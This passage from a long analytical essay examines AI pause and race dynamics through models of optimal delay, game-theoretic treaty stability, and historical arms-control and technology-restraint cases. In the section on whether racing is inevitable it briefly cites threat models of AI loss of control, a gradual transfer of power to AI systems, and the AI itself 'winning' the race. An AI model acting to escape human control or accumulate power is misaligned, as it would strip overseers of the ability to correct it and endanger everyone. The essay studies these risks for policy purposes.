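| Jones | It stays the same | Lost growth and longer lives |
| Bostrom's simple model | It falls by a fixed proportion each year | Ordinary deaths |
| Bostrom's detailed model | It falls fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible | Ordinary deaths and later benefits |
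| Gan | It falls as safety knowledge accumulates, at an unknown rate | Danger from existing models, lost services and lost lead |

The assumed rates of risk reduction vary widely. Gan's fitted figure of 8.3 percent a month is about 64 percent a year, much faster than the 10 percent used to illustrate Binder's rule. With Gan's rate in that rule, an initial risk of 30 percent and b at 0.1 percent a year, the best delay falls from 34 years to under 6. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the best delay would be about 119 years. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year would make it 30 years, since each year of research would remove more risk than waiting added, until no risk was left. Governments might manage a six-year agreement, but very few agreements of any kind have to last for a century.

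There is little evidence for any of these rates. Gan's figure is inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measured. Amodei is optimistic about safety research on today's models but gives no number, and he runs a company that wants to keep building models.

Lowering the 75 percent doesn't solve the problem for people who think AI is less dangerous than the AI Futures Project does. When Gan reruns the scenario with chances of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and lowers the ceiling on risk to match, research still needs the same productivity to keep both promises.

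Spending to reduce the risk may be able to replace some of the waiting. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5 percent of output a year. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that 1 percent would be more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and that the best level of spending exceeds 20 percent of output in some scenarios.

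These sums also depend on how well the spending works. Paying for more safety research is more attractive if nobody can afford to run useful experiments than if researchers mainly need time, or access to models that don't exist yet. Gan also notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. Under an agreement that allowed only safety work, some of the extra money might still make AI more powerful.

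Fixing the length of a pause in advance is risky when the rate is unknown, because an agreement that ends on a set date doesn't limit the danger that remains when it ends. Ending the agreement only when the danger falls below a set level would limit it, but the delay could then be any length. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A leader acting alone could sustain only the 12-month delay.

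## When rivals would agree to hold back

The models discussed so far have one decision-maker, who can stop as soon as stopping is best. Rival companies and governments have to guess what the others will do, and may all race toward a result that none of them wants. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

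### A two-player example

Suppose two countries can each build superintelligence. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, the first to build it safely gains 100 and the other gains nothing, while each loses 100 in a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 30 from a safer world and the AI it already has. If both race, they neglect safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent. Each country then has a 25 percent chance of winning safely, so the expected value of a mutual race is 0.25 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 for each.

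Whether a country would break an agreement depends on the risk of racing alone. If that risk is 30 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, which is more than 30. But the other country may find out and start racing too, which turns the 40 into −25. If the chance of detection is d, breaking the agreement is worth

40(1 − d) − 25d = 40 − 65d,

which is less than 30 when d is above about 15 percent. Inspectors could miss five breaches out of six and still make cheating unprofitable.

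If racing alone carries a 40 percent risk, racing alone is worth only 20, and neither country would break the agreement even if nobody could detect the violation. So restraint is easier to maintain when the technology is more dangerous. Safety research can make restraint harder to maintain, because methods that cut the risk of racing alone from 40 to 30 percent would give each country a reason to cheat.

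| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country, 30% risk when racing alone | Payoff to the first country, 40% risk when racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 30 | 30 |
| The first races, the second holds back | 40 | 20 |
| The first holds back, the second races | −30 | −40 |
| Both race | −25 | −25 |

In both columns, a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. When the risk of racing alone is 40 percent, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and which one the countries reach depends on trust. A country that holds back instead of racing gains 10 if its rival also holds back and loses 15 if its rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 60 percent confident that its rival will.

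New technology can change the prize, the risk and the chance of detection. If the prize rose to 150 when the risk of racing alone was 30 percent, breaking the agreement would be worth 75, and deterring it would take a detection chance of about 51 percent. If safety research instead cut the risk of racing alone to 20 percent, a country that discovered a breach would lose 20 on average by staying out of the race and 25 by joining it. Its threat to join would not be credible, so detection might not deter anyone. Better verification would raise the chance of detection. The calculation assumes that a country finds out early enough to catch up, which is less likely if the response window is short.

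### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think racing is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this description but sets out the payoffs behind it. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Its table gives each side a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, though only the order of these numbers matters.

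The two-player example is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of racing alone is 30 percent and nobody can detect a breach. At 40 percent it becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, so each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will. Parties to a treaty have to catch and punish cheats in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt they only have to convince each other that they will comply, though they may still need inspections to do it.

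A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out where one game turns into the other. Its author assumes that mutual restraint pays nothing, that the winner of a race gains W at the loser's expense, and that a catastrophe costs each side D. The risk of catastrophe, p, is the same whether one side races or both. Racing alone then pays (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

p > W / (W + D).

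The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country under attack can retaliate, whereas a country that loses the race to AGI cannot. In his view, people would have to put the risk of catastrophe "well north of 50%" before an agreement could work. The formula gives 50 percent only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The two-player example fits this pattern, since its threshold of 35 percent would rise to 50 percent if restraint were worth nothing instead of 30.

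This is a good answer to Ash, but it shows only that an agreement could be stable, not that rivals would reach one. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any risk below 100 percent. The ratio of D to W also depends on who is judging. A commenter on the post points out that for an individual decision-maker, superintelligence could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person might value winning nearly as much as they feared catastrophe, and their threshold would then be close to Ash's.

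### How competition erodes safety

Rivals who have decided to build AI still have to choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of safety. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

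The chances of disaster in the table are calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2, which means the range of capability is twice as large as the most a team can gain by abandoning safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
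| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the danger increases with more rivals, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is only 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it didn't know how close its rival was, it would have less reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates inspections, because a visit that proves a rival is keeping an agreement might also reveal how close it is to winning.

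The weakest premise is that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. When e is 1, both outcomes are worth 0. Some generals and company founders may see it that way, but anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat would take more care than these teams do. The teams also can't agree to stop, so one of them always builds the AI.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same logic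 applies in the two-player example, where a mutual race is worth −25 but staying out is worth −30.

In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work. An agreement to limit compute might therefore make each eventual system more dangerous if only a few firms are racing, and less dangerous if there are many. This result depends on firms choosing to put extra resources into safety work, and on that work being effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

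The researchers also find that a firm can benefit from committing to a slower, safer path if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would commit them in a way that a promise does not.

Competition can also delay deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments instead of running its own. The paper finds that premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

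### Stopping only if the rival stops

Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to a decision about an agreement, because each of its two firms can choose when to stop. Until they stop, they advance at the same speed. The hazard rate of a catastrophe depends on the more advanced firm's technology and rises as that technology advances. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. If both stop, the danger ends and both keep earning from what they have already built.

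A firm wants to continue development as long as the percentage gain in profits from the next step exceeds the added risk of catastrophe. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 5 percent and carry a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, the firm continues. As the technology advances, the risk eventually equals the gain. Beyond that point, each firm would like to stop if the other does.

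If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race can't go past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too. The race also can't end before the point where a monopolist would stop.

These limits can still allow a high risk of catastrophe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profits depend on how advanced its technology is and on its market share. With illustrative values and market shares fixed at half each, the firms stop after a cumulative risk of 0.25, or a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. If a technological lead wins market share, the chance in one illustration is between 44 and 78 percent, with the higher figure arising in the equilibrium where one firm chooses its stopping point first and the other responds. Even perfect monitoring doesn't make firms stop early if competition for customers is strong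 enough.

The result can be much worse if firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps increasing the danger. When the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer that the other stop first.

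Restraint also depends on trust. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be reckless and will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until the catastrophe. If it is moderate, it can be an equilibrium for both to stop immediately or for both to race forever. Faster detection can then worsen the outcome before further increases in speed improve it, because a firm that will soon learn its rival's decision is tempted to wait for that news before stopping.

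Information usually helps in this model and usually hurts in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, but the models concern different kinds of information. It is safer for a laboratory to stop when it knows that a rival has stopped, but knowing that a rival is close behind makes it tempting to hurry. Ideally, an agreement would let inspectors confirm that a laboratory had stopped without revealing its progress to competitors.

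Fudenberg and Koh's most doubtful assumption is that a firm that stops can never start again. A real laboratory could resume training within days, and their account of how rivals might come to stop leaves out the temptation to restart. They also assume that all the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, which excludes the state risk from existing models.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter racing?

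It seems natural that rivals would be more careful if more were at stake. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is wrong if a catastrophe would hit everyone equally. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to the runner-up. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the payoffs in Tan's model as

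Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each player wants to be the leader as soon as the first line exceeds the second. Since (1 − π)D appears in both, it cancels, and the players start racing when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because rational players deploy there even though they expect to lose.

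For example, let π = 0.7, I = 10 and S = 0. The race begins when V reaches about 14. If D is 100, deploying has positive value only when V is above 57. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 443, but the race still begins at about 14. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the race more foolish but does not delay it. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because they would leave the prize for winning intact.

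In the two-player example, a country choosing between racing alone and letting its rival race alone faces a 30 percent risk either way, so only the prize matters. But if both countries can hold back, nobody builds the system and that risk disappears. The harm from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out of the comparison, and greater harm makes restraint more attractive. Tan's result therefore requires that somebody will deploy anyway. He acknowledges this when he contrasts his game with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins and the prospect of great enough harm can make cooperation stable. In Tan's game, the race is already under way and the rival is assumed to accelerate by default.

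Tan's other strong premise is that the runner-up gets almost nothing. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or making winners share the prize. With the numbers above and D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the runner-up receives at least 43 percent of the prize. A promise to share would be hard to enforce against a country that had just gained power over all the others.

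*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that fear of losing control could make a moratorium serve each state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

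The paper's main variable is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. The table gives the levels of harm at which equally advanced states change their behaviour, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Assumptions | Cost above which mutual pausing is stable | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
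| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a stag hunt, and above 8.9 they pause whatever their rival does. Suppose instead that one state, the leader, would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with the other assumptions unchanged. When the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause.

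The problem is that a state that "pauses" in this model can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. If both states pause, one of them eventually builds it safely. So the states are choosing between a dangerous race and a slower, safe one, and the slower race is much more attractive than giving up superintelligence indefinitely. The model is therefore a better argument for a pause that will make AI safe than for a moratorium that may never end.

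Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing polls, open letters and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and the United States has since refused to slow development. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections may lead a ruling party to neglect the country's long-term interest.

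### Is racing inevitable?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a safety treaty was a fanciful hope. He thought a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, and that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's. They first argue that a race would be too dangerous even if AGI let its owner dominate everyone else. The dangers they list include loss of control of AI, misuse by the winner, a preventive war by a country that expects to lose, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. They then question whether AGI would bring domination.

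They concede that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race. But they don't think this is certain, and they argue that a country's own behaviour influences whether its rival races. Suppose, in the two-player example with a 40 percent risk of racing alone, that a rival who sees the country racing has a 40 percent chance of holding back. Racing is then worth −7. If visible restraint would raise that chance to 70 percent, holding back is worth 9. Tan's model leaves out this influence, so in it the country gains nothing by waiting.

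In a 2023 TIME article, the researcher Katja Grace makes a similar case against describing AI development as an arms race. She argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. She adds that investors and researchers have a motive for describing AI as a race, because they may gain from beating a rival company even when most people don't care which company wins. Her analogy works only if rushing AI development is dangerous, and people who think the danger is small will see no reason to slow down.

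Some of these disagreements concern payoffs. Ash and the blogger could both put the risk at 10 percent and still disagree about a treaty, because they weigh catastrophe differently against victory. Whether AGI brings lasting domination and whether the runner-up gets nothing, as Tan claims, are also questions about payoffs. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. More evidence of danger might not change these officials' minds. For that, the prize for winning would have to be smaller or defeat less frightening.

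Other disagreements are about how large the risk is. Grace and someone who thinks the risk is low may want exactly the same things, and tests or accidents could bring their views closer together. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about payoffs, risk, and what a rival would do.

Beliefs about risk affect the terms of an agreement even if both governments value every outcome the same way. Suppose one government thinks racing alone carries a 40 percent risk and the other thinks 30 percent. The first would keep the agreement without any inspections of its own territory, but the second would be tempted to cheat. Inspectors would need at least a 15 percent chance of catching the second government to deter it, unless somebody could persuade it that the risk was above 35 percent.

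## What past restraint on technologies shows

Rivals who agree to hold back have to keep doing so while science advances, and many people doubt that anyone can manage this for long. They think somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible and useful. Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of this idea in *The Future of Humanity* and called it the technological completion conjecture.

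### The technological completion conjecture

The conjecture is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* is broader and covers every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, not just the important basic ones.

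Bostrom's reason is that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. A government can delay a line of research by refusing to fund it, but better instruments and theories may eventually make the work so easy that a tiny effort succeeds, or somebody may reach the same capability by another route. The conjecture's condition would still hold under an agreement that covers only AI, because the rest of science would continue. So if the conjecture is true, somebody will eventually build superintelligence, provided it is possible and counts as an important basic capability.

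Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continued. A moratorium on superintelligence that nobody ever lifted or broke would be an example of the second. He adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it.

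Like the vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture sets no date. It is compatible with superintelligence in 2030 or in 3030, so a restraint that has lasted fifty years doesn't refute it. Many of the best delays in the models of optimal timing were a few decades or less, so an agreement could last long enough even if it eventually failed, as the conjecture predicts.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes the much stronger claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies that people can change which technologies come first. Historical cases are better evidence about this dispute than about Bostrom's conjecture, because even a delay of a few decades would count against Mechanize's claim.

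### Six attempts at restraint

| What people held back | Who held back | How long | What later technology did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear missiles | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Treaties from 1972 to February 2026, with gaps | Satellites made missile silos easy to count |
| Nuclear tests | At first three nuclear powers, later most of them | Since 1963 above ground, since the 1990s underground | Better seismology made underground tests easier to detect |
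| The spread of nuclear weapons | Nearly all countries without them | Since 1970, with some breaches | Centrifuges made secret plants easier to build |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Nearly all countries | Since 1987 | Substitutes made the chemicals unnecessary |
| Biological weapons | Most countries | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach | Biotechnology made such weapons easier to develop |
| Babies from edited embryos | Scientists and many governments, without a worldwide treaty | Until a breach in 2018 | New editing tools made the procedure much easier |

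Only the last row concerns a capability that nobody had when the restraint began. In the other five, somebody already had the capability, and the restraint limited how many weapons states built, who acquired them, or what people used. Those five cases are evidence about whether restraint can last, but they can't be counterexamples to Bostrom's conjecture.

### Why arms control is rare

States waste a great deal of money by arming against each other, and both sides would be better off agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they seldom do, is only part of the reason. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but a visit that confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack it.

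In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret while another watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that the watcher notices work that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the work. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than caught without it. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and it includes λ because success also reveals the cheating.

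Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10 percent. The watcher then needs at least a 33 percent chance of noticing secret work in each period. If new technology raised λ to 15 percent, the watcher would need at least a 59 percent chance. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of success would reveal so many military secrets that the watcher would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible when λ is 10 percent but not when it is 15 percent, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

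Technology can therefore ruin a deal by speeding up the forbidden work, or rescue one by letting inspectors check compliance without learning much else. The terms also affect how much monitoring a deal needs. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb makes much less difference to a state that already faces a hundred.

In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections exposed no secrets, even if the watcher could respond only slowly to a breach. That conclusion, which seems to conflict with the importance of the response window, depends on the assumption that a state can't arm very much within one period. That assumption is reasonable for warships, but it would fail for AI if a single secret training run could give a decisive lead.

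### Counting ships, missiles and explosions

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships until the mid-1930s but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked, but the British government feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

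The same difficulty recurred in the Cold War. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of nuclear missiles and bombers on both sides. The Soviet Union refused the inspections this would have required, and American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972, when the two countries signed the first agreement limiting long-range missiles, satellites could photograph the silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

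Satellites could not keep track of smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty of December 1987, which abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles, relied instead on American access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

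This is good evidence that a clever device can make a deal possible, but Soviet politics had also changed. The country had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and its politicians had come to believe that the army opposed inspections mainly to hide its incompetence. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can enable arms control, according to a summary by New Books Network. Friendly relations don't seem necessary, since War on the Rocks finds that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

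Better monitoring didn't make the agreements permanent. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020, according to HCSS (2024), a Dutch research institute. The last treaty on long-range weapons was due to expire in February 2021, but the two governments extended it for five years, according to CSBA, an American think tank. Russia broke several agreements, but a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that American monitoring and timely responses helped prevent it from gaining a clear military advantage by doing so.

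In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Better seismology later removed one obstacle to a full ban, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. The treaty still depended on governments' willingness to join, and it has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested nuclear weapons in the first quarter of this century.

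### Programmes that are easy to hide

Centrifuges, unlike satellites, made limits on nuclear weapons harder to verify. To make a bomb from uranium, a country must first enrich it, which means raising the share of one rare isotope. Early enrichment plants covered enormous areas and used as much electricity as a city. Coe and Vaynman note that enrichment plants are typically large and few, which makes a ban on producing bomb fuel easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs. But centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast, need much less space and power than the early plants did. Iran built one centrifuge plant inside a mountain. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to other countries.

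Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, though many others could build them. Building them has become considerably easier, so the continued restraint must owe a good deal to alliances, inspections, the threat of punishment, and the fact that many governments don't want the weapons.

Iraq shows the danger of inspections that fail to reassure other countries. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. They needed to search his palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but the same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American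 officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. Similarly, if a government refused to open its data centres to inspectors, other countries might not be able to tell whether it was hiding a forbidden AI project or only protecting military secrets.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how badly a treaty without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Outsiders learned its scale mainly from defectors, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Much of Iraq's biological programme also came to light partly by chance, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country over a family quarrel. A state that cheats skilfully may therefore appear to comply for a decade or more. Historians of the Soviet programme report that the United States later gave up an opportunity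 for routine inspections in Russia, mainly to protect its own research on biological defence.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world authority can make a state join a treaty or obey it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), concludes that environmental treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying must be in each state's own interest. He thinks most treaties do little to change what states do. His main exception is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

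Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains how the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked. Members threatened to stop trading in the chemicals, and in products containing them, with any country that stayed out. Companies that wanted to keep selling abroad therefore wanted their governments to join, and members never had to carry out the threat. Rich countries also paid poor ones for the cost of switching, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

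The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, had a weak penalty for missing targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to join. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, and by 2005 they were 30 percent above that target. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the only penalty for an illegal training run were a stricter limit in a later deal that the offender could reject.

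Barrett admits that the conditions for protecting ozone were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, chiefly by causing skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to sell the new ones. Without substitutes, countries would have had to give up refrigeration or suffer the trade penalty, and many might have refused to give it up. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so members later had to extend the protocol to cover them.

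The case is also compatible with the completion conjecture. People gave up one way of keeping food cold but kept the capability itself, which was what they cared about. Restraint of this kind is much easier than giving up a capability altogether.

### Restraint by scientists

Biologists have sometimes restrained their own research without a treaty. In 1974 a group of them called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules, including the use of weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. This technology helped to end the restraint safely rather than prolong it, and advocates of a pause on AI usually hope for the same outcome.

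Restraint on human reproductive technologies has lasted longer. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that in 1997, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, wrote that the fear of human clones was "just another form of racism". The United States nevertheless stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and other countries took similar steps. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The editing tool he used had been available for only about six years.

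*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes a point much like Ord's about eugenics, and adds that countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though success might make them more competitive. The gene-edited babies born in China support Bostrom's point, because somebody did obtain the capability once it became easy, and also Grace's, because hardly anyone has used it since.

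### Were the abandoned technologies worth much?

Grace argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, and vaccines against strep A. American regulators barred those vaccines from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. She notes that Alexander Fleming observed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Neglect caused that delay, though, and is unlikely to slow AI.

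Her organisation has since collected cases more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) reports on three:

- Cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year, at a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
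- Nuclear power has met bans in some countries and costly rules in others. American safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers with Covid might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one until several vaccines had already been approved.

The estimates of these benefits are rough. The cases also suggest how restraint can reinforce itself. Engineers usually learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it, so limits on nuclear plants slowed the improvements that would have made new plants attractive. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Norms of restraint can be fragile, however. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, and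 within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

One objection is that many of these technologies weren't very valuable to the people who gave them up. Grace herself wonders whether countries avoid some weapons because they aren't useful. AI Impacts considers a version of this objection the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone but adds nothing to a utility's profits. The gains that people gave up might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

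That weakens the comparison with AI, because companies can sell AI directly. But some of the value was available to private buyers. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by switching from coal to nuclear power. Grace would also say that the objection assumes AI is valuable, and that superintelligence isn't valuable if it would probably kill the people who built it. Like her thin-ice analogy, this argument persuades only people who already think the danger is large.

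### What the sample can show

People compiled these lists by looking for restraint, so the lists can't be used to estimate how often restraint works. A list of six successes would look the same whether campaigners had tried to hold back ten technologies or six hundred. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names about a dozen further candidates, from airships to nuclear explosions for construction, that nobody on the project has investigated. Some of those may have failed for commercial reasons.

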